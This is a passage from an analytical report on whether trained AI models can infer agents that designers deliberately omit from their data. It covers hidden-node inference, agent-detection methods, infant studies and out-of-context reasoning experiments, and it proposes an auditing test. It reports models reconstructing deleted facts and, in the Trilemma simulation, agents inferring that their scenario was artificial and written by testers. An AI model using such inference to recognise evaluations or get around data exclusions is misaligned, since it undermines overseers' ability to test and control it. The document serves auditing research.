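Hidden units do not always distort the inferred links among visible ones. *Learning Networked Dynamical Systems via Neural ODE-based Graph Structure Inference* (2026) recovered every link among the visible parts of simulated spring systems in all three trials, with 30% of the parts hidden. The results were less consistent for a model of nerve cells, where one of three trials failed almost completely with only 10% hidden. An auditor with a clear map of how the herds affect each other therefore cannot conclude that nothing else affects them.

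An AI that can intervene could also detect hidden agents by removing visible ones and observing the effects. Liang, Fan and Lü (2025), in *Deterministic Frequency—Domain Inference of Network Topology and Hidden Components via Structure—Behavior Scaling*, simulated players who repeatedly play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game of cooperation and betrayal, with each of their neighbours. The strength of the signal in a player's payoffs is proportional to the player's number of neighbours, including hidden ones, so it can be used to estimate that number. The researchers then removed visible players one at a time and noted whose signals weakened, which identified the visible neighbours. Any remaining neighbours had to be hidden.

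In a network of 600 players, this method found between 92% and 99% of the links from visible players to hidden ones, but it estimated the number of hidden players much less precisely. When there were 10, it could only narrow the number to between 2 and 79, and when there were 80, to between 6 and 310. The lower bound assumes that the visible players share hidden neighbours as much as possible, and the upper bound assumes that every link leads to a different hidden player. An AI might therefore know which herds the poachers disturb but have almost no idea how many poachers there are.

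### Replacing a hidden agent with memory

A learner that only wants to predict the herd does not have to count anything. In the two-unit example, the herd's last two values determine what the poachers are doing, because x₂ is whatever is needed to explain the latest change. Substituting this into the equations gives

x₁(t + 1) = 1.3·x₁(t) − 0.4·x₁(t − 1),

which contains no x₂. For the run that starts at (1, 1), it predicts 1.3 × 1.5 − 0.4 × 1 = 1.55, exactly as in the table. Memory of the herd's own past has become a stand-in for the poachers.

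In *Network Reconstruction in Consensus Algorithms with Hidden Agents*, Tyloo (2026) uses the same substitution in reverse, to recover hidden agents from the memory they add to the visible agents' behaviour. In his model, followers adjust their states towards those of their neighbours, some of whom are hidden leaders. He first fits weights that predict the followers' next states from their last three, then works out which leader would produce those weights. With nine followers and one leader, he recovered the links in both directions and estimated the strength of the leader's own memory at 0.156, when the true value was 0.1.

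With several leaders, different arrangements of hidden agents can produce identical weights. Tyloo obtained a unique answer only by assuming that no two leaders influence the same follower and that influence between a leader and a follower is equally strong in both directions. A learner without such knowledge could predict the followers perfectly and still not know who leads whom. Forbidding an AI to use variables for hidden agents therefore barely affects its forecasts if it can remember enough of the past, but may keep it from identifying individual agents.

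### Agents that training never showed

Neural networks can learn to reconstruct the trajectories of hidden agents if their training data includes such agents. *Structural Inference under Hidden Agents* (Gong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied three simulated systems: balls joined by springs, electrically charged particles, and Kuramoto oscillators, which pull each other towards a shared rhythm. Each had five visible agents and between one and five hidden ones. During training, the researchers masked some agents in complete recordings and taught a network to reconstruct their trajectories from the rest. A second network inferred which agents interact from the completed set, and the two networks then alternately improved each other's results. At test time, the system received only the visible trajectories.

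The table compares this with a network that used only the visible agents. Since there are two types of link, guessing would be right about half the time.

| System | Hidden agents | Links among visible agents, ignoring hidden ones | Links among visible agents, modelling hidden ones | Links between visible and hidden agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Springs | 1 | 89.7% | 99.7% | 98.4% |
| Springs | 5 | 68.8% | 93.1% | 75.9% |
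| Charged particles | 1 | 71.4% | 79.5% | 71.1% |
| Charged particles | 5 | 59.0% | 66.6% | 54.7% |
| Kuramoto | 1 | 85.0% | 91.8% | 88.6% |
| Kuramoto | 5 | 58.3% | 68.5% | 58.6% |

Modelling the hidden agents improved the results for the visible ones every time. Part of the improvement may come from the extra training data, since the simpler network was trained without the masked trajectories. The approach also helped with recordings of real people walking. When the researchers hid the seven joints of one person's left arm, reconstructing them reduced the error in predicting the rest of the body from 0.0125 to 0.0078.

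These networks were given the number of hidden agents. To estimate that number, Gong and colleagues trained a separate version for each number from zero to five and chose the number whose version best predicted the visible agents. For springs, the choice was right at least 83% of the time. For charged particles, accuracy fell from 92.3% with no hidden agents to 45.5% with five. For Kuramoto oscillators, it fell from 87.5% to 24.7%, not far above the 17% expected from guessing among six options.

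Many exclusions would allow an AI to model some hidden causes, such as lions, but not others, such as poachers. Gong and colleagues tested a similar case by training a network to reconstruct two hidden agents in spring systems that contained additional hidden agents it could not represent. Accuracy on the visible links fell from 92.3% with one additional agent to 77.1% with three, so modelling the permitted agents did not make up for leaving out the additional ones.

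The results were much worse when training did not include the hidden agents' trajectories. On the spring systems, the researchers tested three versions that learned only from errors in predicting the visible agents. With one hidden agent, the error in reconstructing its trajectory was more than 150 times as large as with full training. The versions still identified about 98% of the links among visible agents correctly, but this accuracy dropped to between 72% and 74% with two hidden agents and to exactly 50% with four or five. Full training gave 95.6% with four hidden agents and 93.0% with five.

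Gong and colleagues write that this result describes the three training objectives they tested and does not settle what other objectives or models could do. They explicitly do not call it an impossibility result, though a designer might take it as evidence that a learner driven only by prediction error cannot recover agents it has never seen.

The reported figures suggest that the failure may be temporary. In one version, the network that infers links was trained beforehand and kept fixed, so only the reconstruction of hidden agents had to be learned. With one hidden agent, the error in predicting the visible agents was 2.2 × 10⁻⁴. The same design reached 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, about 15 times lower, after training on the hidden trajectories. Training was meant to reduce this error, and reconstructing the hidden agent well would have reduced it greatly. The training did not find that solution, but a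 better search might.

In *Data-driven inference of hidden nodes in networks*, Hoang, Jo and Periwal (2019) inferred the states of hidden units from visible data alone. They simulated 100 units that switch between two states, hid 40 of them, and recorded the other 60 for 40,000 steps. Their algorithm starts by assigning the hidden units random states. It then estimates how strongly each unit influences every other, changes the hidden states to fit those estimates better, and repeats both steps until the predictions for the visible units stop improving. It recovered 96.6% of the hidden states.

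To find the number of hidden units, Hoang and colleagues multiplied the error on the visible units by 1 + (hidden units ÷ visible units) and chose the number that minimised the result. This gave the right answer in simulations with 10, 20, 30 and 40 hidden units. In recordings of 80 cells from a salamander's retina, the unadjusted error kept falling as they added hidden cells, but the adjusted error was lowest with four. The learner's count, like the break-even point, therefore depends partly on how heavily the learner penalises complexity.

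Hoang and colleagues had a large advantage because their algorithm already used the correct form of equation for the simulated units. An AI that has to discover how poachers behave as well as what they are doing faces a harder problem. It is still rewarded with lower prediction error for solving that problem whenever the evidence gap is above zero. So a designer can expect the difficulty of the search to cause a delay, but cannot reliably predict how long it will last.

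The success of full training is the more immediate concern, because each test sample in Gong and colleagues' simulations could have its own pattern of links. The network had learned how hidden agents of a familiar kind affect visible ones, and could apply this to groups it had never seen. An AI trained on reserves where cameras filmed the poachers could reconstruct poachers' movements in a reserve whose records omit them. Designers who delete the poachers from one reserve's data therefore need to check whether the AI has learned from other data how poachers and herds move together.

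## Telling a hidden agent from another hidden cause

A learner that has inferred how many hidden causes there are, and where, still has to work out what kind of causes they are. Poachers, thunderstorms and a wrong assumption about how animals react to heat could all produce the same residual in the herds' records. Nineteenth-century astronomers faced this problem when they correctly attributed irregularities in Uranus's orbit to an unseen planet, Neptune, but wrongly proposed another unseen planet to explain irregularities in Mercury's.

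### Neptune and Vulcan

By the 1840s, astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from the orbit that Newton's law of gravity predicted. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier complained that people had proposed every possible explanation without evidence for any of them. *The advance of Mercury's perihelion* (Berche and Medina, 2024) quotes a passage in which he mentions resistance from the ether (a substance then thought to fill space), a large moon, an unknown planet, and a law of gravity that became less exact so far from the Sun. Le Verrier chose the planet and calculated where it had to be. In 1846, Johann Galle in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of where Le Verrier had predicted.

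Mercury's orbit had an anomaly too. Its perihelion, the point nearest the Sun, moves by about 5,600 arcseconds per century as seen from Earth, or roughly one and a half degrees. The slow wobble of Earth's axis accounts for 5,026 arcseconds and the pull of the other planets for about 532, which leaves 42.6. According to *Empirical Foundations of Relativistic Gravity*, Le Verrier estimated the unexplained part at 38 arcseconds in 1859, and Simon Newcomb raised the estimate to 42.95 in 1882.

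The residual was so small that it hardly affected everyday forecasts. Laskar (2017) recounts in *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune* that Le Verrier's tables predicted one stage of Mercury's passage across the Sun in 1845 to within 18 seconds, while the standard Berlin tables were off by 77. A mistaken input, such as the wrong mass for Venus, could not easily explain the residual. Venus contributes about 278 arcseconds, so it would have to be about 15% heavier than astronomers thought to account for the residual, but two independent estimates of its mass agreed to within 3%.

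Le Verrier again proposed a planet, this time inside Mercury's orbit, but the planet, later called Vulcan, does not exist. Professional and amateur astronomers searched for it for decades. *Prehistory of Transit Searches* (2018) mentions a catalogue, published in 1879, of real or supposed sightings of such bodies crossing the Sun between 1761 and 1865. In 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity replaced Newton's law and accounted for 42.98 arcseconds of the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, which matches the observed value well within the measurement error.

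*Dark Energy, Paradigm Shifts, and the Role of Evidence* (2014) points out that Le Verrier reasoned in much the same way both times. The philosopher Karl Popper described even the Neptune hypothesis as an attempt to protect Newton's theory from refutation by adding an assumption. That assumption was a good one because Galle could use it to decide where to point a telescope, and what he saw did not depend on the orbit of Uranus.

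A wrong law produces errors wherever it applies, while a hidden body mainly affects whatever is near it, so a proposed change to a law can be tested on cases other than the one it was meant to explain. In the 1890s the astronomer Asaph Hall showed that Mercury's orbit would make sense if gravity weakened with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2, but the same exponent gave wrong results for other planets.

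An AI with data from many reserves could tell a hidden cause from a faulty rule by comparing where its errors occur. If it has the wrong rule for how heat affects animals, it will make similar errors in every hot reserve, whereas poachers cause errors only in reserves with animals they hunt. This comparison would not show whether the hidden cause was an agent.

### Would it act differently if the effects changed?

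An agent acts for the sake of a result, while a planet or a thunderstorm does not. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) builds on this difference, defining an agent as a system that would change how it behaves if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water perfectly, but it is not an agent because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

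Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy and a quarter of the time it slips the wrong way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it tries to go left, with probability 0.3. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this, the mouse starts going left. It would also switch sides if the ice made it slip the wrong way more than half the time.

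Two more experiments show what the mouse is after:

- The experimenter gives out cheese regardless of where the mouse ends up. The mouse stops adapting to changes in the ice, so its position was only a means to the cheese.
- The experimenter makes the mouse's position independent of its choice. The mouse stops adapting to where the cheese is, so it had been adapting for the sake of what its choice would bring about.

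Kenton and colleagues turn these experiments into an algorithm that labels each quantity in a system as a decision, a goal or neither. In the reserve, rangers could saw off the rhinos' horns so that killing a rhino would earn nothing. Storms would come as often as before, but poachers who heard about the dehorning would go elsewhere.

The algorithm can find an agent only if the agent can learn about the experimenter's change and respond to it. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat carries on as before, so by itself it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and the process that created it together form an agent. Similarly, a wire snare in a reserve does not adapt to anything, but if snares turn up in new places whenever rangers clear the old ones, the snares and the poachers who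 set them form an agent.

The algorithm is guaranteed to give the right answer only under strong assumptions, for example that every agent makes the best available choice whatever the experimenter changes. If these assumptions fail, it may label something a decision when it isn't one. The algorithm also treats two agents with exactly the same goal as one, so it would not separate two poachers who pool their earnings.

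Kenton and colleagues note that if a model omits an agent's decision but includes what the decision directly affects, the algorithm labels those effects as decisions. Suppose the AI has records of rhino deaths and horn sales but none of poachers. Deaths fall when horns lose their value, and they would stop responding to the price if a dead rhino no longer led to a sale. The number of deaths therefore meets the definition of a decision. It serves as a stand-in for the poachers, since it responds to incentives as they do.

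### Randomised patrols

In the original reserve, storms on half the nights would explain the herds' movements exactly as well as poachers do, so an AI without weather records cannot tell the two apart by watching.

Now suppose the rangers toss a coin each afternoon to decide whether to patrol that night. They drive with bright lights that anyone near the fence can see, and the patrols themselves don't disturb the herds. Poachers stay away on patrol nights, so each herd flees with probability 0.4. If storms are the cause, half the patrol nights are stormy like any others, and each herd flees with probability 0.5. When poachers are the true cause, the average evidence for them from one herd on one patrol night is

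0.4 log₂(0.4/0.5) + 0.6 log₂(0.6/0.5) ≈ 0.029 bits.

Two herds give 0.057 bits a night, slightly less than double what one herd gives, because the herds also tend to do the same thing under the weather hypothesis. This is still about 50 times the 0.00115 bits a night that two herds gave as evidence of a shared cause in the earlier calculation. Ten herds give about 0.25 bits. No number of herds can give more than one bit in a night, because under the weather hypothesis every patrol night already has an even chance of being calm.

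If the poacher hypothesis starts 20 bits behind the weather hypothesis, closing the gap takes about 350 patrol nights with two herds and about 80 with ten. If the rangers patrol on half of all nights, 350 patrol nights take nearly two years. The evidence builds up faster if the poachers make up for lost visits. If they come on every unpatrolled night, each herd flees with probability 0.6 on those nights, which gives another 0.029 bits per observation.

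It matters that a coin decides which nights the rangers patrol. If they patrolled only on dry nights, the weather hypothesis would also predict that each herd flees with probability 0.4 on patrol nights, and the evidence would be zero. It would also be zero if the patrols were secret, because poachers who couldn't tell which nights to avoid would come on half of the patrol nights, as usual.

An AI needs only a log of patrols that somebody else randomised, perhaps for reasons unconnected with the AI. A designer worried that the AI will infer an agent, and not just a shared cause, should therefore look closely at records of anything agents would want to avoid or exploit.

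Even so, patrol nights show only that the cause responds to patrols, since lions that dislike headlights would also stay away. To separate lions from poachers, the rangers could keep the lights but change what they mean, for instance by announcing that the cars now carry tourists and nobody who can make an arrest. The lions would still avoid the lights, but the poachers would come back once they found out. This test comes closer to Kenton and colleagues' definition because it changes only the effects of entering the reserve.

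### Goals and reflexes

A learner that can only watch needs a different test. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of describing the same behaviour. A device description is a rule that turns each input into an output. An agent description names a goal and predicts whatever would best achieve it. The approach comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who observed that some systems are easier to predict by asking what they want. A falling stone is easier to predict from physics, since "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A Go program may consist of a huge list of numbers, so "it wants to win" is a shorter description of its behaviour.

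The calculation is an application of Bayes' rule. Let M_d be the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the device rules under consideration, and M_g the same average over all the goals. If both kinds of description start out equally likely, then

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_d + M_g).

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each device rule set the triangle's next move based on its last move and the kind of square in front of it, which allows more than 10¹⁴ different rules. The agents had only four possible goals, one for each balloon. Both devices and agents could make occasional mistakes.

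| What the triangle did | Better description | Evidence for it (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | 28 |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | 10 |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | Agent | 17 |
| Set off for one balloon, then switched to another | Agent | 49 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 3.6 |

The triangle that took the long way round still counted as an agent, because something that simply reacted to walls would have been unlikely to reach its balloon. The result for the triangle that switched balloons depended on what kinds of agent the test allowed. When agents could not change goals, the same path gave about 40 bits of evidence that the triangle was a device. A learner can therefore fail to recognise an agent because its idea of agents is too narrow.

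Kenton and colleagues object that the test considers only what a system actually does, so it may mistake the rock in the pipe for an agent. They also point out that the description of very simple behaviour is already too short for a goal to shorten it. These are fair criticisms, but the method they propose needs experiments, which an AI trained on a fixed set of records cannot run.

The behaviour in the patrol data is so simple that the records barely favour either a device or an agent, because "stays away when the lights are on" is about as short as "wants to avoid arrest". The same is true of Dennett's thermostat, which can be described as "heats when the room is cold" or "wants the room warm". An AI would learn more from varied behaviour. If the intruders also avoid the full moon, change gates after an arrest and follow the rhinos when rangers move them, a device description needs a separate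 rule for each habit, while a single goal covers them all as long as the AI knows enough about the reserve to work out what a poacher would do.

A powerful learner would lose little accuracy if a designer tried to prevent such an inference by permitting device descriptions and forbidding goals, just as it would if the designer banned a hypothesis by name. Orseau and colleagues point out that if the devices include every computer program, one of them is an interpreter that can run any agent, and using it adds at most a fixed number of bits to the description. This guarantee is much weaker for a learner that also penalises slow programs, since working out the best action for a goal can take a long time.

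### A hand behind the beanbag

Humans infer hidden agents before they can talk. In *Secret Agents*, Saxe, Tenenbaum and Carey (2005) let 12-month-olds play with a beanbag to show them it could not move by itself. The infants then watched it fly over a low wall onto a stage, up to ten times, thrown by someone out of sight. In the test, the beanbag flew in again and a human hand came onto the stage from either the same side or the opposite side. Infants tend to look longer at things they don't expect.

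For other infants, a toy train replaced the hand, or a furry puppet that had already jumped around by itself replaced the beanbag. The researchers also repeated the original test with 10-month-olds.

| Age | What came over the wall | What appeared afterwards | Looking time, opposite side | Looking time, same side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | Beanbag | Hand | 8.1 s | 6.1 s |
| 12 months | Beanbag | Toy train | 7.7 s | 7.6 s |
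| 12 months | Puppet | Hand | 12.1 s | 14.5 s |
| 10 months | Beanbag | Hand | 10.5 s | 8.4 s |

Sixteen of the 20 infants in the first group looked longer when the hand came from the wrong side. The difference for the puppet was not statistically reliable. So the infants seem to have expected a hand where the beanbag came from, but had no such expectation about a train, or about a hand when the moving object needed no one to throw it. A follow-up, *Knowing Who Dunnit* (Saxe, Tzelnic and Carey, 2007), found that infants of 7 and 10 months also used the beanbag's motion to infer the position of a hand, but not of a toy block.

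It is less clear what the infants thought the hand was. The researchers suggest that infants may treat a hand as a cause because it is the right shape for throwing, because they often see hands move things, or because they already think of hands as having goals. Only in the last case would the infants be inferring an agent in Kenton and colleagues' sense.

*Toddlers infer unobserved causes for spontaneous events* raises another doubt, that infants may find a hand more plausible in one place than another without having assumed that anything caused the motion. An experiment by Muentener, Bonawitz and colleagues (2012), in *Mind the Gap*, avoids part of this problem because the hand was always in the same place. Some toddlers saw a block start moving by itself and slide across a stage, while others saw it come out from behind a barrier already in motion. When the researchers removed the barrier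 to show a hand, toddlers looked for 17.62 seconds if they had seen the block start, but 9.96 seconds if it had emerged moving. The second group seems to have expected someone to be there.

Toddlers also connect hidden agents with unpredictability. Wu, Muentener and Schulz (2016), in *The Invisible Hand*, showed toddlers with an average age of 20 months two causes, each with its own effect, in a fixed alternating order. Some toddlers then saw the order change, with each cause still producing its usual effect. Others saw the effects swap, so that each cause produced the other's usual effect. Toddlers looked equally long at both changes, so neither was more surprising in itself.

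When the researchers then revealed a hidden hand, toddlers looked at it longer if only the order had changed than if the causes had become unreliable. This suggests that unreliable causes had led them to expect someone. The result was the same for an unfamiliar agent, but not for unfamiliar objects that were not agents.

### Seeing agents that are not there

Unpredictability is poor evidence of an agent. In Orseau and colleagues' test, the triangle that moved at random had a 92% probability of being a device, because no goal predicted its moves. In the reserve, the toddlers' expectation would lead a learner to attribute every irregular storm to intruders, though it may be reasonable in a home where people cause most surprises.

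Adults make similar mistakes. *Motion, identity and the bias toward agency* (Fields, 2014) reviews many experiments, beginning with Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel's, in which people attribute intentions to geometrical shapes moving on a screen. In one experiment, V-shaped figures that seemed to be hunting the viewer made people worse at tracking several moving objects. Even professional physical scientists accept more purpose-based explanations when they have to answer quickly. An AI trained on human writing may pick up the same habit of guessing at motives.

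Fields reports, however, that 18-month-olds do not treat an object as an agent merely because it moves by itself. Whether it reaches the same end in different ways seems to matter more. In one experiment, six-month-olds watched a plain block travel around an obstacle to a target. Infants who had seen it use two equally good routes were surprised when it later made an unnecessary detour. Reaching the same end by different routes is also a sensible cue by Orseau and colleagues' standard, since one goal explains both routes.

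The usual evolutionary explanation for the bias is that mistaking a predator for the wind is worse than the reverse. Fields thinks this explains why the bias exists but not how the mind produces it, and suggests that infants treat agents as the default cause of anything that changed while they weren't looking. If missing a poacher is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, a ranger should go out whenever the probability of poachers is above 1%, so she can have good reason to go out without believing that poachers are there. A designer who sees an AI take precautions against intruders should check whether it thinks intruders are likely or only that missing one would be very bad.

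When two explanations fit the data equally well, the prior decides between them. An AI that has learned from other reserves that storms cause nine in ten such patterns and poachers cause the rest will keep odds of 9 to 1 for storms no matter how long it watches the herds. With randomised patrols, it would take about 110 observations of single herds on patrol nights to make the odds even. An AI trained mostly on accounts of poaching might start with the odds reversed and believe in nonexistent poachers until patrol data corrected it. Le Verrier had a similar prior after Neptune, when one more unseen planet looked like a good explanation for Mercury's orbit.

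If storms are the true cause, patrol nights count against the poacher hypothesis at almost the same rate, about 0.029 bits per observation. But the AI can keep the hypothesis by adding that these poachers can't see the lights or don't care about arrest. The amended hypothesis makes the same predictions as the weather hypothesis, so further patrol nights can't favor one over the other. The extra assumption lowers the amended hypothesis's prior, but an AI that considers agents very likely to begin with may still accept it.

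No experiment can rule out a hidden agent that is capable enough, because a superintelligence that wanted to look like the weather could do so perfectly. The AI also cannot test for distant superintelligences by changing what their actions achieve and watching them respond. A designer therefore cannot count on evidence to correct an AI's mistaken belief in them.

An exclusion can even lead an AI to infer the wrong agents, just as the ban on believing in Kennedy's assassination led an agent to believe in conspirators. An AI that may not consider poachers but may consider other people could conclude that the rangers frighten the herds, and recommend keeping the rangers out of the reserve at night.

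## Testing whether a trained model has inferred the omitted agents

Estimating the evidence in an AI's data shows what a learner could infer from it, but finding out what a trained model has inferred takes an experiment. The most useful precedents for such an experiment come from research on cities, coins and arithmetic.

### City 50337

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, asked whether a language model could use hints spread over many documents to work out a dangerous fact that had been deleted from its training data. In their main example, they trained models on distances between familiar cities and a place labelled only "City 50337". The models could then identify the place as Paris, although the new training data did not include that fact.

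This is out-of-context reasoning, in which a language model uses information spread across its training data and absent from its prompt. *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) gives a simpler example. A model that immediately names the winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature for the year Taylor Swift was born has presumably combined two facts without writing down any steps. Evans, who worked on the city experiment, says researchers often can't be sure whether a model reasoned or remembered, so they look for answers the model is very unlikely to have memorised.

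The researchers fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, which means they trained the finished model further on new examples. They hid five places: Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. For each, they chose 500 known cities at least 2,000 km away and wrote questions about the distance and compass direction, in five phrasings. With some comparisons among the hidden places, that made 5,045 examples per place and 25,225 in all. They also added a random error of up to 200 km to every distance and rounded the result, so that a model could not simply match memorised figures.

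On distant cities it had not seen in training, the average model was off by 283 km. When the researchers asked which city a code stood for, it gave the right name 56% of the time. It also gave 57% probability to the right local food in a list of five, where the other four were from neighbouring countries. To answer that question, the model has to identify the country from the code and then recall what people eat there.

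A model might answer "Paris" just because Paris is famous. The researchers therefore used as a baseline for open questions how often each model gave the same answer when asked about the other codes. For multiple-choice questions, the baseline was the model before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models beat both baselines. An ordinary GPT-3.5 with up to 200 of the training examples in its prompt did not, which suggests that the fine-tuned models had inferred the cities during training rather than when they were asked.

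GPT-4 was much better than GPT-3.5 at identifying the cities. It also did better on the other three tasks where the researchers compared the two models, even though it was no better at predicting new examples of those training tasks. Two models can therefore predict equally well but differ in what they have inferred.

The failures came mostly from the models' strong priors. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul, even after training on distances to nearby Turkish cities. The models could tell London from Paris but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city, so the researchers chose five famous places.

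In another task, the models learned from single coin flips. It takes at least 122 flips to tell a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time with 90% accuracy. When asked which of the two coins they had seen, all the models favoured the 80% coin, but those trained on it favoured it more strongly. The researchers used this difference to correctly identify which coin 22 of 24 copies of GPT-3.5 and all eight copies of GPT-4 had trained on. An auditor who had questioned only one model would have missed what it had learned.

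### A label and a familiar answer

The city experiment was easier than inferring excluded agents in two ways. The model could tell from the code name that there was something to identify, whereas records with the poachers deleted contain no code name for them. The instructions with every example also explained that a GPS company had encoded real cities.

A label also gives the model a place to store its conclusion. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. They could produce the effect by adding one fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal state wherever the code name appeared. In *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues deliberately store information in this way, teaching a model new relations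 by training only its representations of new words.

Treutlein and colleagues removed the label in a task called Mixture of Functions. They picked two of five simple functions, such as *x* − 1 and 3*x*. Each of 6,000 training documents showed three inputs and outputs from one of the two, without naming the function or indicating that there were two. The models learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly. They did poorly at choosing the right pair from a list, though better than the baseline, and they could identify how many functions there were. So a model can form some idea of an unnamed hidden structure, though much less reliably than it can identify a labelled city.

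That task leaves the other advantage in place, because the model already knew about subtraction and multiplication, just as it already knew about Paris. In a further test, models learned functions as unusual as *x* + 883, but even that combines familiar parts. Wang, Engels and colleagues suspect that, in general, fine-tuning pushes the model towards a representation of the concept that it already has.

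The experiments may show models recognising a known concept from its traces, not inventing a new one. This limit gives little assurance that a model won't infer poachers, since any model trained on ordinary text has learned that concept. The results are much weaker evidence that a model could infer a kind of agent nobody has described.

### Recognising a source from its behaviour

An AI that has read about poaching and then sees herds run must reason from an effect back to its most plausible cause, which philosophers call abduction. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) tested this with three made-up chatbots. Pangolin always replies in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl prefers words that begin with vowels. The researchers fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, on descriptions of the chatbots but not on any of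 their replies. They then showed each model a conversation in which its own earlier replies followed one of these habits, and asked the model its name.

GPT-4o called itself Pangolin 49% of the time before seeing any German replies and at least 84% of the time after seeing one or more, so only the increase counts as inference. It failed to name the other two, and seeing Axolotl's replies made it less likely to answer "Axolotl". GPT-4o mini failed to name any of the three. Since both models date from 2024, these failures are weak evidence about current models.

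The second experiment moved the replies into training as well. Over seven rounds, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on replies with more and more words that began with vowels. A copy that had first learned the descriptions reached 50% such words after four rounds, while a copy that hadn't learned them took all seven. The first copy called itself Axolotl most often after the second round. By the sixth, it did so less often than at the start, even though its behaviour had kept moving towards Axolotl's. The researchers think it may have been forgetting its earlier training. An auditor who relied on questioning the finished model would have concluded that it had made no connection.

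### Guessing a motive that nobody mentioned

Evidence from 2026 models comes from *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026), a study of honesty. It simulates a company in which AI agents run employees' accounts on Slack, a workplace chat service, and have to divide up two tasks. Bob must work on one of the tasks with either Alice or Carol, who are both data scientists. Alice's agent learns from private messages that she refuses to work with Bob because he has harassed her, and Carol's agent learns the same about Carol. Neither woman has told the other, and the agents are instructed to keep such things private. Each agent therefore sees a colleague avoid Bob's task for reasons that aren't quite convincing.

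The researchers searched the written reasoning of eight open-weight models (ones that anyone can download) for guesses about the real reason, using 82 runs with the strictest confidentiality instructions. The search matched set patterns of words and found 670 sentences, across 63 runs, in which an agent considered whether somebody else was avoiding or disliked Bob. In 62 runs Alice's or Carol's agent considered this about the other woman, and in 19 the agent of Dan, who chairs the discussion, did too. The researchers treat 63 as a lower bound because the search would have missed other wordings. But the count includes any runs in which an agent considered the possibility without coming to believe it.

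Alice's and Carol's agents usually reasoned from their own employee's secret. They already had the right hypothesis and only had to apply it to a second person.

Bob's agent was given no such secret. The researchers studied it in 70 runs with milder confidentiality instructions. In 38 of them, neither Alice's nor Carol's agent clearly revealed that Bob was the problem. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, read the reasoning turn by turn and had to support every label with an exact quotation. By its count, in 8 of those 38 runs Bob's agent explicitly considered that a data scientist might not want to work with Bob. It dismissed the idea in six and left it open in two. In one typical case, it checked Bob's old messages with both women, found them cordial and dropped the idea. In the 32 runs where one of the other agents had revealed the problem, Bob's agent drew the conclusion in 29.

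Not all of the eight cases were unaided, since one followed a question from Dan's agent about whether Bob was the obstacle and another completed a vague remark. Dan's agent also opened every discussion by asking for the obstacle and listing possibilities, including "a colleague". Bob's agent did not tell him in any of the 38 runs that someone was avoiding him, so anyone reading only its reports would have found no clear sign of the guess.

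A guess of this kind can change what an agent does. In one run, Alice's agent first proposed Carol for the task with Bob. It then considered that Carol might have her own reasons to avoid him, and privately offered to take the problem to their manager together.

*Trilemma* also contains a much closer match to excluded agents in the researchers themselves, who built the company, wrote everyone's messages and left themselves out of the story. Of the 350 agents in the 70 runs, 90 reasoned at some point that the situation, the people or the data were artificial, often because they attributed an odd detail to whoever had written the scenario. Another 38 noticed only that the environment was simulated, mostly because the clock moved forward whenever they used a tool, and did not go on to infer an author.

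An OpenAI model made these judgements in three stages. It first listed 3,768 suspicious-looking sentences, then kept 1,417, discarding the rest mainly because they described ordinary facts of the agents' world, such as colleagues also having AI assistants. Two DeepSeek models produced 71 of the 90 cases. These models have presumably read a great deal about AI testing, so here too they are recognizing a familiar idea. Still, an AI that attributes its inputs to whoever built its world already has part of the belief that coerced explanations depend on.

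### Twin training sets

A test for excluded agents could combine these methods. The design that follows is a proposal, not an established procedure.

The designer first simulates the reserve with ten herds, using the flight probabilities and randomised patrols described earlier. Poachers come on half of the unpatrolled nights, so each herd flees on 45% of all nights. The designer then writes five sets of nightly records in the same style and fine-tunes several copies of one model on each.

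| Training set | What the records contain | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Poachers | The effects of poachers, with no mention of them | The case in question |
| Quiet | Herds that each flee on 45% of nights, independently | Shows what the model would have thought anyway |
| Storms | The effects of storms on a quarter of all nights, with no mention of them | Separates an agent from a shared cause |
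| Shuffled | The poacher records, with the nights in each column reordered separately | Shows whether the wording gives the poachers away |
| Labelled | The poacher records, with notes that name the poachers | Shows whether the test can detect the belief at all |

The storm records match the poacher records in how often each herd flees and how often herds flee together. The only difference is that storms occur regardless of patrols.

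The model needs enough data to infer the omitted agents. The earlier break-even figure of 2,300 nights for ten herds now applies only to unpatrolled nights, so breaking even takes about 4,600 nights in total. Real networks can need more, so the designer should generate several times as many.

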